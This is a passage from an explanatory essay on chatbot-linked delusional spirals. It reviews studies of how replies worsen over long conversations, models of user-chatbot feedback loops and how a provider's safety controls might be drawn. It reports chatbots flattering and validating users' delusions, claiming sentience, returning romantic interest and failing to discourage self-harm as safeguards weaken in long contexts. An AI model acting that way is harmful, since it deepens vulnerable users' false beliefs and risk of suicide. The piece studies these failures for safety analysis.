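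Shimgekar and colleagues measured delusion-related language with DelusionScore, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a text is to contain it. With GPT-5 as the chatbot, the score rose by 0.021 per turn for users modelled on the delusion-related forums and fell by 0.013 per turn for users modelled on people who posted about topics such as cooking and engineering. The results were nearly the same with two small open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

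They then gave GPT-5 the user's current score before each reply, and the score fell by 0.019 per turn for the vulnerable users. This is the most useful part of the study because it shows that the earlier rise depended on how the chatbot replied. If the simulated users had been bound to escalate with any partner, the score would still have risen. The score measures wording, though, not belief or distress. The researchers acknowledge that two language models in conversation may reinforce each other in ways a person would not.

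Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in the ordinary chat interface, referred a simulated user to outside help about equally often over twenty turns, but at different points in the conversation. ChatGPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and less and less afterwards. ChatGPT-5 started low and did so most near the end, when the user was likely to be deepest in the delusion. Comparing only the totals would make the two look equally safe. The sample was small, with 14 conversations for each version and interface, and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

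The same study raises a doubt about the other three. Researchers usually access a model through its API, the interface for programmers, rather than the app that people use. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app. Through the API, ChatGPT-5 showed mostly bad behaviours in August 2025 and mostly good ones in October, although its name had not changed. The app tests used temporary chats, so the team could not study the effect of memory.

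A larger problem is that the simulated users put pressure on the chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues told theirs to plan messages likely to draw out a failure, and the scripted patients in *The Slow Drift of Support* became more demanding by design. A chatbot whose behaviour never changed would still fail more often late in such a conversation, because the hard messages come late. The important question is whether the chatbot becomes more careful as the danger grows. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of simulated delusion and rising distress, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more when the user was delusional, and several smaller open models intervened less. When asked to assess distress, the models recognised it in nearly every late turn, but the weaker ones didn't act on it.

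SIM-VAIL also offers some evidence that a single reply can affect later ones. The researchers replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unedited copy, and the gap had not clearly shrunk after five turns. The effect was fairly small, and the study did not follow it beyond five turns.

### Replaying real conversations

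Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, came closest to running the experiment that isolates drift. They took 589 excerpts, each up to about twenty messages long, from the real conversations of 18 people who had reported delusions and other harm. At each user message, they had a newer model write the next reply. They never fed these replies back into the conversation, so every model responded to the same user messages. This let them test whether adding earlier messages from the same conversation changed the replies.

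When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The two figures may not cover quite the same material, because passages near the start of a conversation don't have 350 messages before them. In a separate analysis that controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved badly in the text, each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy, which is perhaps surprising, since sycophancy is the usual explanation for these cases.

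This is good evidence that long context by itself makes some replies worse, but it has weaknesses. The ratings came from another model, which agreed with human annotators about 78% of the time. The added text came mostly from GPT-4o, so the newer models were continuing conversations they would probably not have had.

Repeated chance also appears in the same data. The original transcripts had a high rate of delusional replies, 86.2%, because the researchers had picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the rate was 50.3%. Some of the gap may come from differences between versions, since GPT-4o had written only about two thirds of the originals. But much of it is probably chance, because a model that gave a dangerous reply in the transcript often gives an acceptable one when run again. GPT-5.4 had a much lower rate, 15.6%, though its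 replies also got worse with more context.

### OpenAI's safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI described drift in its own product in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), which concedes that safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, the model first gives a hotline number to a user who mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be. Still, a company has little reason to volunteer such a weakness unless it has seen it.

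Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, which staff had selected as likely to cause failure. In *DelusionEval*, a later model, GPT-5.4, still got worse as conversations grew longer, but the two tests measure different things. In OpenAI's test, the user asks for self-harm instructions, and a model can pass by withholding them. Moore and colleagues counted it as a failure if the model did not actively discourage the user.

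Even if a model doesn't drift, the chance that a person encounters a failure grows with the number of conversations. If 95% means that one difficult conversation in twenty goes wrong, a person who has twenty of them has a 64% chance of at least one failure. OpenAI's cases are harder than normal use, so this overstates the risk for most people, though it may not do so by much for someone who returns every night in distress.

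By May 2026 OpenAI was treating risk as something that can build up across conversations as well as within one. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use later. The company reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. It does not give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many failures remain. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence or delusion. OpenAI still calls the problem "a difficult, long-term challenge".

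### Real users over weeks

None of these tests can detect accumulation, because a simulated user can't lose sleep. Detecting it requires human participants. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

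On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays. People who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Accumulating harm would produce this pattern, but participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may choose more. Use was also light compared with the cases in court, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

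An earlier seven-day study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), shows why a comparison group matters. Participants felt less lonely after each session with a chatbot, and their loneliness also declined over the week, but it declined slightly faster in the control group. The relief from each session shrank from day to day, so benefits probably don't grow by the same amount each day, and harms may not either.

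Research on persuasion gives a rough idea of how much of one conversation's effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the effect faded at a constant rate, about 97% of it survived each day. By the formula above, the combined effect of daily conversations of equal strength would level off at thirty or more times the effect of one.

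That number is not a credible forecast, and a large experiment suggests it is far too high. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

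Many small pushes therefore need not add up to a large one, and anyone who explains a harm by accumulation has to show that the small effects accumulated. The experiment does not rule out accumulation in cases like Sewell's. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, which may not have been often, whereas a companion character can return to the same subject every night. An average over 3,160 people could hide a severe effect on two or three of them. The covert chatbot also argued against what its users already thought, while the chatbots in the delusion cases often agreed with their users.

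## The user and the chatbot as a feedback loop

The eight-week persuasion experiment measured only the chatbot's influence on the person. In the delusion cases, the user may also influence the chatbot. A user's odd idea would change the chatbot's reply, which would then change what the user thinks and types next. This would be a reinforcing feedback loop, in which a change in one part leads to further change in that part in the same direction. Leveson's control loops, when they work, instead bring a process back within limits.

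### How one turn feeds the next

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a loop could form. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Two of the team treat patients in UK mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis or mania. Three of the team, including one of those clinicians, work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind.

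Their account combines tendencies of chatbots with tendencies of people. Chatbots are sycophantic, and they tend to take on whatever role the conversation suggests and to write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. Developers also give them human-like features. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias) and reason toward conclusions that comfort them (motivated reasoning). They also prefer the company of those who think as they do, and readily attribute feelings and intentions to machines (anthropomorphism).

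These habits meet for the first time in training, because the people whose ratings make chatbots sycophantic have the same biases as everyone else. In a conversation, the loop then runs like this:

1. The user tells the chatbot about a worry. In the team's example, colleagues went to lunch without the user, who suspects that they did it on purpose.
2. The chatbot validates the suspicion in confident, sympathetic prose.
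3. The user takes this as a second opinion from a knowledgeable companion and holds the suspicion more firmly.
4. The user's next message is more insistent. It joins the chatbot's own earlier agreement in the context window, and both shape the next reply.
5. Memory, or instructions that the user has saved, can carry the suspicion into new conversations.

A second loop may operate alongside this one. Talking to a chatbot carries no risk of rejection, so a socially anxious person may come to prefer chatbots to people and then meet fewer people who would disagree with them. Dohnány and colleagues also expect the danger to be greater for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

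The weakest part of the account is probably the companionship in step 3. The team concedes that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people easier to sway. In a general-knowledge task, whether people saw the chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in their beliefs better than whether they saw it as conscious. Chatbots also back down too easily when a user challenges them, so a user who voices doubt may get doubt back, which means the loop does not favour false beliefs as such.

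To show that the mechanism is possible, the team had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play the chatbot. They ran 300 conversations, ten for each of thirty pairings of personas, and a third copy rated every message for paranoia. More paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the simulated user's next message (coefficient 0.37), and the reverse held too (0.45). However, the researchers had assigned the chatbot its personas, some of which were designed to reinforce paranoia. The result shows that two language models can increase the paranoia in each other's messages. The team calls much of its proposal speculative and does not claim to know how common the pattern is.

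### Nineteen chat histories

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in real conversations. They obtained the chat histories of nineteen people, some through contacts in the media and others through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. The histories contain 390,447 messages. Ten of the nineteen people mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight.

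A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning that the writer appeared to believe something impossible or wildly implausible. Jokes, fiction and figures of speech did not count. The labelling model received each message along with the three before it.

The researchers checked the program's labels on a sample of messages against the majority view of three human raters, who agreed with one another only moderately. The raters agreed with 75% of the delusion labels on chatbot messages and 67% of those on user messages. The program caught 82% of the chatbot messages and 80% of the user messages that the raters had marked. It labeled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

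Mehta and colleagues then tried to predict each label from the labels before it. They allowed for four pathways of influence:

- from chatbot to user, which they call belief reinforcement
- from user to chatbot, or belief mirroring
- from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, or belief entrenchment
- from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones, or self-consistency maintenance

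Every pathway has a running total, z, of the influence that past delusional messages still have. The appendix to the paper gives the rule for updating it:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here u is the number of delusional messages that have arrived along the pathway since the influenced speaker last wrote, and λ sets how quickly influence fades. The update happens once per turn of the influenced speaker, and z goes back to zero at the start of each conversation. Two sums turn the totals into predictions, with C for the chatbot and H for the human:

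log-odds that the user's message is delusional = α(H) + β(CH) × z(CH) + β(HH) × z(HH)

log-odds that the chatbot's message is delusional = α(C) + β(HC) × z(HC) + β(CC) × z(CC)

In each pair of letters, the first is the source of the influence and the second is the speaker it affects. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each α is a baseline and each β is the strength of a pathway. For a typical person in the sample, the baselines give a 5% chance that a user's message is delusional and a 7% chance that a chatbot's message is.

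| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on self | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is by far the strongest initially, but it has the least effect on average. It fades so fast that only 22% remains by the time the chatbot replies. Even so, one delusional message from a typical user raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7% to about 21%, though this effect is almost gone by the third reply. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from 5% to only about 8%, but that influence lasts longer.

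The chatbot's influence on its own later replies was the largest on average. For about a quarter of all chatbot messages, it multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven. It was also the steadiest influence. When it was high, it tended to stay high for as many as 17 replies, compared with four for the user's influence on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user pushes it.

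### How influence stacks

The flywheel effect occurs when delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades, so each one adds to what remains from earlier ones. If every message endorses the belief, the total influence levels off at 1/(1−k) times that of a single message, where k is the fraction of influence that survives each turn. The same formula applied to harm that only partly fades overnight. For the chatbot's influence on itself, k is e^(−0.27), or 0.76, so the total is about 4.2 times the influence of one message. For the user's influence on the chatbot, k is 0.22 and the total is about 1.3 times.

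That calculation counts the newest message in full. The rule in the appendix also decays the newest message, which lowers each total by exactly one message, to about 3.2 and 0.28.

This changes which pathway looks stronger. If the newest message counted in full, the user's influence on the chatbot would add about 7.3 to the log-odds, more than the 5.3 from the chatbot's own earlier replies. Under the appendix's rule, which the researchers fitted to the data, the user's influence adds 1.6 and the chatbot's earlier replies add 4.0. The strengths in the table can therefore be interpreted only with that rule, and comparing 5.68 with 1.25 directly leads to the wrong conclusion.

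With 4.0 added to its baseline, a typical chatbot that has endorsed a delusion many times in a row has about an 81% chance of doing so again, even if the user has stopped. By a rough calculation, that chance would fall to 50% after about ten more replies. Starting a new conversation would return it to 7% immediately, because the model resets every total to zero.

The "chatbot on self" effect may include more than consistency, though. A long role-play about a conscious machine will produce one delusional reply after another because of its subject, and a statistical model that has only yes-or-no labels can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the chatbot's earlier replies. The reply-swapping experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues gives the flywheel some support, although their simulated user was also responding to the calmer replies.

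### When the loop dies out

Whether a loop dies out depends on how much of a change comes back after one round. Suppose the user becomes one unit more convinced, the chatbot shifts by 0.8 of that change, and the user then shifts by 0.8 of the chatbot's change. The user has become another 0.64 units more convinced. The next round adds 0.41, and the user's total shift, including the first unit, approaches about 2.8 units. If 1.1 units came back instead, each round would be larger than the one before, and growth would stop only when the user was nearly certain and the chatbot was agreeing with nearly everything.

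In the fitted model, a loop can either last or die out. The influence of any single message always fades, so a loop lasts only if the accumulated influence makes new delusional messages likely enough to replace the old ones. Putting the average values from the table into the two sums gives an approximate answer, assuming the speakers alternate and each message counts in proportion to its probability of being delusional. For the average participant, the loop dies out. Wherever the conversation starts, it settles at a level where about 6% of the user's messages and 12% of the chatbot's are delusional.

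But it is close. The chatbot's influence on itself varied across people in the sample, with a standard deviation of 0.40. If that influence is one standard deviation above average, at 1.65, and everything else stays the same, the conversation can settle at either of two levels. At the lower level, 19% of the chatbot's messages are delusional. At the higher level, more than 90% are, although the user endorses the delusion in only about one message in six. A conversation like this could stay ordinary for a long time, until a run of bad replies moved it to the higher level, where it would tend to stay. The effect of the same replies would have faded in a conversation with slightly weaker feedback, so the run alone doesn't explain the shift, though an investigator might call it the trigger.

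Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, derive the threshold directly in a simpler model with no data. They track one quantity, the user's log-odds in favour of a delusional view over an objective one. Call it B. In the symmetric case, where the user leans toward neither view, B changes at the rate

dB/dt = aB − 2r sinh(B)

The first term is the feedback, whose strength, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery. The second term pulls the user back toward being undecided, at a speed set by r. When B is small, sinh(B) is almost equal to B, so the rate is roughly (a − 2r)B. A small lean therefore shrinks to zero if a is below 2r, and if a is above 2r it grows until the second term balances the first, since sinh rises steeply. With r at 0.5, the threshold for a is 1, and at a = 2 the user ends up about 90%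 sure of one view or the other.

The feedback is the product of two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero. A chatbot that never echoes the user creates no feedback even if the user loves flattery, and neither does an echoing chatbot if the user ignores flattery. The loop can entrench a true belief or a delusion, depending on where the user starts. A user already somewhat inclined toward the delusion is more likely to end up believing it, but strong contrary evidence can pull the user out. Ghosh and colleagues did not estimate a or r for any real person, so their model explains why a threshold might exist but can't be used to identify who is above it.

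### What the researchers found in the logs

In their study of delusional spirals, Moore and colleagues read the same kind of logs, apparently from the same nineteen people. They and a language model sorted messages using 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". The codes show some of what the user and chatbot say to each other in the loop, which yes-or-no labels leave out.

Much of that content was about the relationship between the user and the chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. A longer conversation gives every pathway more turns in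 which to operate, but it remains unclear whether affection lengthens conversations or longer conversations lead to affection.

The chatbots also attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. The researchers often saw a chatbot rephrase what the user had said, extend it, and then tell the user how exceptional it was. In step 2 of the loop, the user therefore gets back a larger idea than the one they put in. Chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against the idea.

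Users who thought their chatbot was conscious worried that its developer would erase it, and the researchers had the impression that this fear contributed to new delusions about AI companies. One participant came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The logs also show a gap in the statistical model. Half of the 4,761 conversations had no more than 14 messages, and Mehta and colleagues reset the influence to zero at the start of each one. Their model therefore can't represent anything a person carries from one conversation to the next. But one user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, pasted it into conversation after conversation and kept revising it. The chatbot then told this user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Others devised rituals and coded messages to check that it was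 still "their" chatbot. These users had in effect built a memory feature by hand, which carried the delusion into new conversations.

### Would a perfectly rational user spiral too?

Step 3 of the loop relies on human bias. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a careful reasoner would be safe, using a simulated user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

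The user starts undecided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round the user voices an opinion, choosing between the two answers in proportion to how likely each seems. The chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and makes something up if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

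Every reported fact multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so the user needs to see twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones to reach 99% confidence in a false claim. This happened in less than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half of conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, because the user became certain of whichever opinion came up first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

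Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which of two true facts to present. Each fact has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so a chatbot that always cherry-picks can support a false opinion with a true fact in 64% of rounds. The probabilities also imply that, on average, a user who is less than about 71% sure of the falsehood will drift back toward the truth, while one who is more sure than that will become surer still.

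A user who was warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how often, also spiralled much less. But the rate of spiralling stayed above the baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user noticed the flattery and stopped trusting it. When the researchers combined the warning with a chatbot that reported only true facts, some users still spiralled, probably because selected truths are harder to detect than inventions. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two real users who developed delusions, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

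The paper describes its results as an upper limit on how well people can resist. That seems too strong, since the simulated user gets information only from the chatbot. A person of ordinary judgement who asks a friend or a doctor could do better than a perfect reasoner who talks only to the chatbot. The model best fits someone who has already withdrawn from other people, as several of the users in these cases had.

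Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a similar result and then test it on people. If a chatbot offers only examples that fit the user's current guess, the examples contain no information about whether the guess is right, so the average belief across many users does not change. But each user sees one confirmation after another and becomes more certain of their own guess.

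In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 with the help of a chatbot that supplied further examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Among people who saw random examples, 29.5% found it. With ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9% did, close to the 8.4% for a version told to confirm each guess. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic versions did. The experiment lasted about five minutes and nobody had any stake in the rule, so it was very different from the development of a delusion. It is still useful because the researchers controlled which chatbot each person got, which nobody can do with the chat logs.

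### Cause or accompaniment

Still, someone who became delusional while using a chatbot in 2025 might have become delusional without it. People with psychosis have long built delusions around whatever technology was available. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had delusions about radios and satellites.

Mehta and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing the full model with one in which users influence chatbots but chatbots do not influence users. The full model fitted far better. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the improvement, was 2,988 for three extra parameters. It would rarely have exceeded 8 if the chatbots' messages had not helped predict the users' next ones. With about 181,000 user messages, however, even a modest effect gives a very large statistic, and the average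 effect was modest. The chatbot's earlier messages multiplied the odds that a user's message was delusional by about 1.5.

Even if a chatbot's past replies help to forecast a user's messages, that doesn't prove the replies influenced the user. This kind of evidence, called Granger causality after the economist Clive Granger, can mislead when something unobserved affects both the replies and the messages. For example, a user who has not slept for two nights may write in a way that draws a delusional reply before their own messages become openly delusional. The reply would then predict the user's next message without having caused it.

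Labelling errors make it even harder to tell whether the chatbot's replies affect the user. The labels are often wrong about users, so a chatbot's reply can improve the forecast just by providing a second indication of the user's state. The labelling model also received the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply may have made the next user message look more delusional than it was. The researchers say they can't establish cause, and that an experiment designed to induce delusions would be unethical.

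The sample is also selective. All nineteen people came forward because they or their families believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The data therefore cover only conversations in which the loop, if there was one, took hold, and include nobody who tried out an odd idea on a chatbot, got an enthusiastic reply and then dropped it. They can't be used to estimate how often spirals happen, or to tell whether the pathways are stronger in these people than in everyone else. They may also be out of date, since most of the messages involved GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4 did much better in Moore and colleagues' replay test.

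Another objection is that the labels describe messages and not beliefs. This matters a great deal for the user, who may type things they don't believe or stop mentioning a delusion they still hold. It hardly matters for the chatbot, because the user responds to its text whatever lies behind it. Jared Moore, who has read the transcripts, says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), "People are really believing the AI." One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up convinced that it was a living version of a character.

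Interviews can reveal more about what people believe than labels can. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. However, people looking back on an episode may make it sound more orderly than it was.

Specialists are less divided than one might expect over whether chatbots cause delusions or bring out an existing vulnerability. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor says AI can set off the decline but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, whose team examined 17 cases reported in the press, found clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thinking. This is some evidence against the idea that these people were simply developing schizophrenia, though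 press reports are a poor basis for diagnosis.

Individual cases also differ. Torres, an accountant, had no history of mental illness, according to Chandra and colleagues, but within weeks of using a chatbot he believed he was trapped in a false universe. Jaswant Singh Chail planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021, and *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) treats the delusion as his own and the chatbot as something that helped sustain it. When Chail asked his Replika companion whether it still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin, it replied, "Absolutely I do."

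Sustaining a delusion is less serious than starting one, but it still matters. Odd beliefs are fairly common in the general population. Mehta and colleagues point out that whether a belief is a clinical problem depends mostly on how firmly a person holds it, how much it preoccupies them and how much distress it causes. A chatbot could affect all three without having supplied the original idea. Their data also fit chatbots sustaining delusions better than starting them, since users tended to produce the sudden jumps in delusional content and the chatbots tended to keep it going.

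## Placing the loop in a safety control structure

In CAST, the analyst has to draw the safety control structure, with each controller above the thing it controls. At Citichem the order was obvious, because operators ran the tanks and managers ran the operators. A user and a chatbot have no obvious order, because each keeps changing the other's next message. The analyst can put either one on top, or put the company that provides the chatbot above both. This choice determines whose actions and beliefs the rest of the analysis examines.

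### A loop with no target

Leveson, drawing on the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, gives four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of it, and a way to observe its state. A thermostat meets all four with a set temperature, a switch for the boiler, a simple rule that the boiler warms the room, and a thermometer.

Her book also introduces system dynamics, a way of modelling change that Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s. In these models, a reinforcing loop has no desired value, while a balancing loop compares the present value with a desired one and acts in proportion to the gap, much as a control loop in STAMP enforces a limit.

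Suppose, as an invented example, that a user's conviction grows by 10% with each round of conversation. After twenty rounds it is 6.7 times as strong. If a controller removes 30% of the excess over a set limit in every round, conviction levels off at 1.5 times the limit, but if it removes only 10% of the excess, conviction never levels off. If the controller first checks after ten rounds, conviction has already grown to 2.6 times its starting level. The controller therefore has to correct more strongly than the loop amplifies, and check often. Its limit should also be well below the danger point, since conviction settles above the limit.

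One mistake an analyst will make in treating the user and the chatbot as a control loop is to confuse two meanings of "feedback". In a control loop, feedback is information for the controller, while in a reinforcing loop it is an effect that adds to its own cause. A user who thanks the chatbot, writes longer messages and returns sooner is producing both kinds. An analyst looking for control feedback will take these as signs that the conversation is going well, but in a delusional spiral they may be signs that it is getting worse.

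The other mistake is to look for a controller that did its job badly when there was none. In the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe, neither the user nor the chatbot has a limit on how firmly the user may hold a belief, and neither measures it. A failed controller needs repair, but a missing one has to be created, with a limit and a way to tell when the user is approaching it.

The runaway reaction in the Citichem tank was also a reinforcing loop, since heat speeds up such a reaction and the reaction gives off more heat. Investigators would ask who was supposed to keep water out of the tank, not whether the heat controlled the reaction or the reaction controlled the heat. A CAST analysis can still include a reinforcing loop in its description of the controlled process and how that process changed over time.

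### Three ways to draw the system

| | Chatbot controls user | User controls chatbot | Provider controls the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control actions | Replies, including disagreeing, dropping a role or giving a crisis number | Prompts, editing or regenerating replies, starting a new conversation, closing the app | Training, standing instructions, filters, time limits, memory settings, alerts, suspending an account |
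| Feedback | The user's messages | The chatbot's replies | Chat logs, automatic flags, hours of use, complaints, test results |
| Process model | Context window and memory | What the user believes the chatbot is and how far to trust it | What staff believe about how conversations develop |
| Safety responsibility | Keep the conversation from endangering the user | Judge the replies and stop if they do harm | Keep every user-chatbot pair out of hazardous states |
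| Main weakness | The user can direct the controller | The harm impairs the controller | The controller is remote and sees mostly averages |

Placing the chatbot above the user, as the controller, makes most sense in a crisis. When Sewell told the Daenerys character about his suicidal thoughts, its reply could have made him safer or put him in more danger, so an analyst can ask what a safe reply would have been. The diagram fits badly outside a crisis. The user chooses the character and the subject, can ask the chatbot to play a role in which disagreement would be out of place, and can leave at any time. On Character.AI, users could also edit the character's replies, so the user, supposedly the controlled process, could change the chatbot's record of the conversation. The chatbot also usually acts only when the user writes. A program can carry out a safety task, but someone has to give it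 that task, and this diagram leaves that person out.

Putting the user at the top of the control structure suits most everyday use. Someone who asks for a draft letter has a goal, can correct the draft, and can see when it is good enough. This arrangement fails when the conversation changes the user's own judgement. A pilot who is short of oxygen has the same problem, because the lack of oxygen both endangers the flight and makes the pilot less likely to notice. A user in a delusional spiral checks the chatbot's replies against beliefs that the chatbot has helped to strengthen. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres both suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, which was a fairly accurate process model, but this did not free them from their spirals. The arrangement also gives a safety responsibility to a fourteen-year-old who has just opened an app.

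The provider could do the job of the top controller because it can change every conversation at once, compare thousands of them and set limits in advance. But its process model can be wrong too. A company that tests mainly short exchanges will overrate its safeguards in long ones, and OpenAI corrected its public account of this only in August 2025. Most of the provider's control actions are also slow and general. Training a new model takes far longer than a night's chat, and no employee is watching any particular user and chatbot. To act on one conversation within minutes, the provider has to rely on a program, which brings back the problems in the first column.

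This drawing, unlike the other two, shows when the chatbot is serving as its own safeguard. In Leveson's standard control loop, the controller acts through actuators, such as valves, and observes through sensors. A provider that relies on the chatbot to recognise distress and respond to it is using the chatbot as both sensor and actuator, even though the chatbot is also half of the process that needs controlling. In Moore and colleagues' replay test, chatbots more often failed to discourage self-harm when the context was longer, so this safeguard gets weaker as the conversation goes on. A separate program that reads the conversation without taking part in it might remain more reliable because it would not have to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, but it would still see only text.

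An analyst would probably do best to put the provider at the top and the user and chatbot below it, with arrows of influence running both ways between them and neither marked as controller. The user also needs a separate line up to the provider for settings, complaints and leaving. The analyst can then use CAST to examine what information the user and chatbot each had and what each did, without first assuming that one controlled the other.

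### What the chatbot can and cannot know

The chatbot's process model consists mostly of text. For each reply, the chatbot can draw on its developer's standing instructions, the context window, anything the memory feature supplies, and what it learned in training about people in general. OpenAI's safety summaries add notes about earlier warning signs.

This record can lose important facts. Sewell mentioned his age in his chats, but a chatbot loses that fact if the passage drops out of its context window and its memory did not save it. The record can also mislead, because it includes the chatbot's own earlier replies. If the chatbot has agreed twenty times that a user's colleagues are plotting, the record contains twenty statements that they are, though only the first message may describe anything that happened.

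Several things that matter for the user's safety never reach the chatbot unless the user types them:

- how much the user is sleeping
- whether the user still sees friends and family
- whether the user has stopped or changed a medication
- what has just happened at home or at school
- whether the user believes what they are typing

A chatbot can sometimes guess at a user's condition, but only from what the user writes. Users mention insomnia, and rapid, rambling messages may suggest mania. But Morrin and co-authors warn that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. When a user stops writing, the chatbot can't tell whether they have gone to bed or are in danger.

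The provider can observe a little more than the chatbot. Its servers can log when each message arrives, so staff or a program could notice that someone has been writing at three in the morning for nine nights, even if the chatbot never receives the time. Only the user, a relative or a doctor could know about a missed dose, which is a good reason to include other people in the diagram.

A correct process model is also not enough, since the weaker language models in *Lost in Delusion* recognised distress without acting on it. An investigator therefore has to establish separately what information the chatbot had and how it was designed to respond to that information.

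### The levels above

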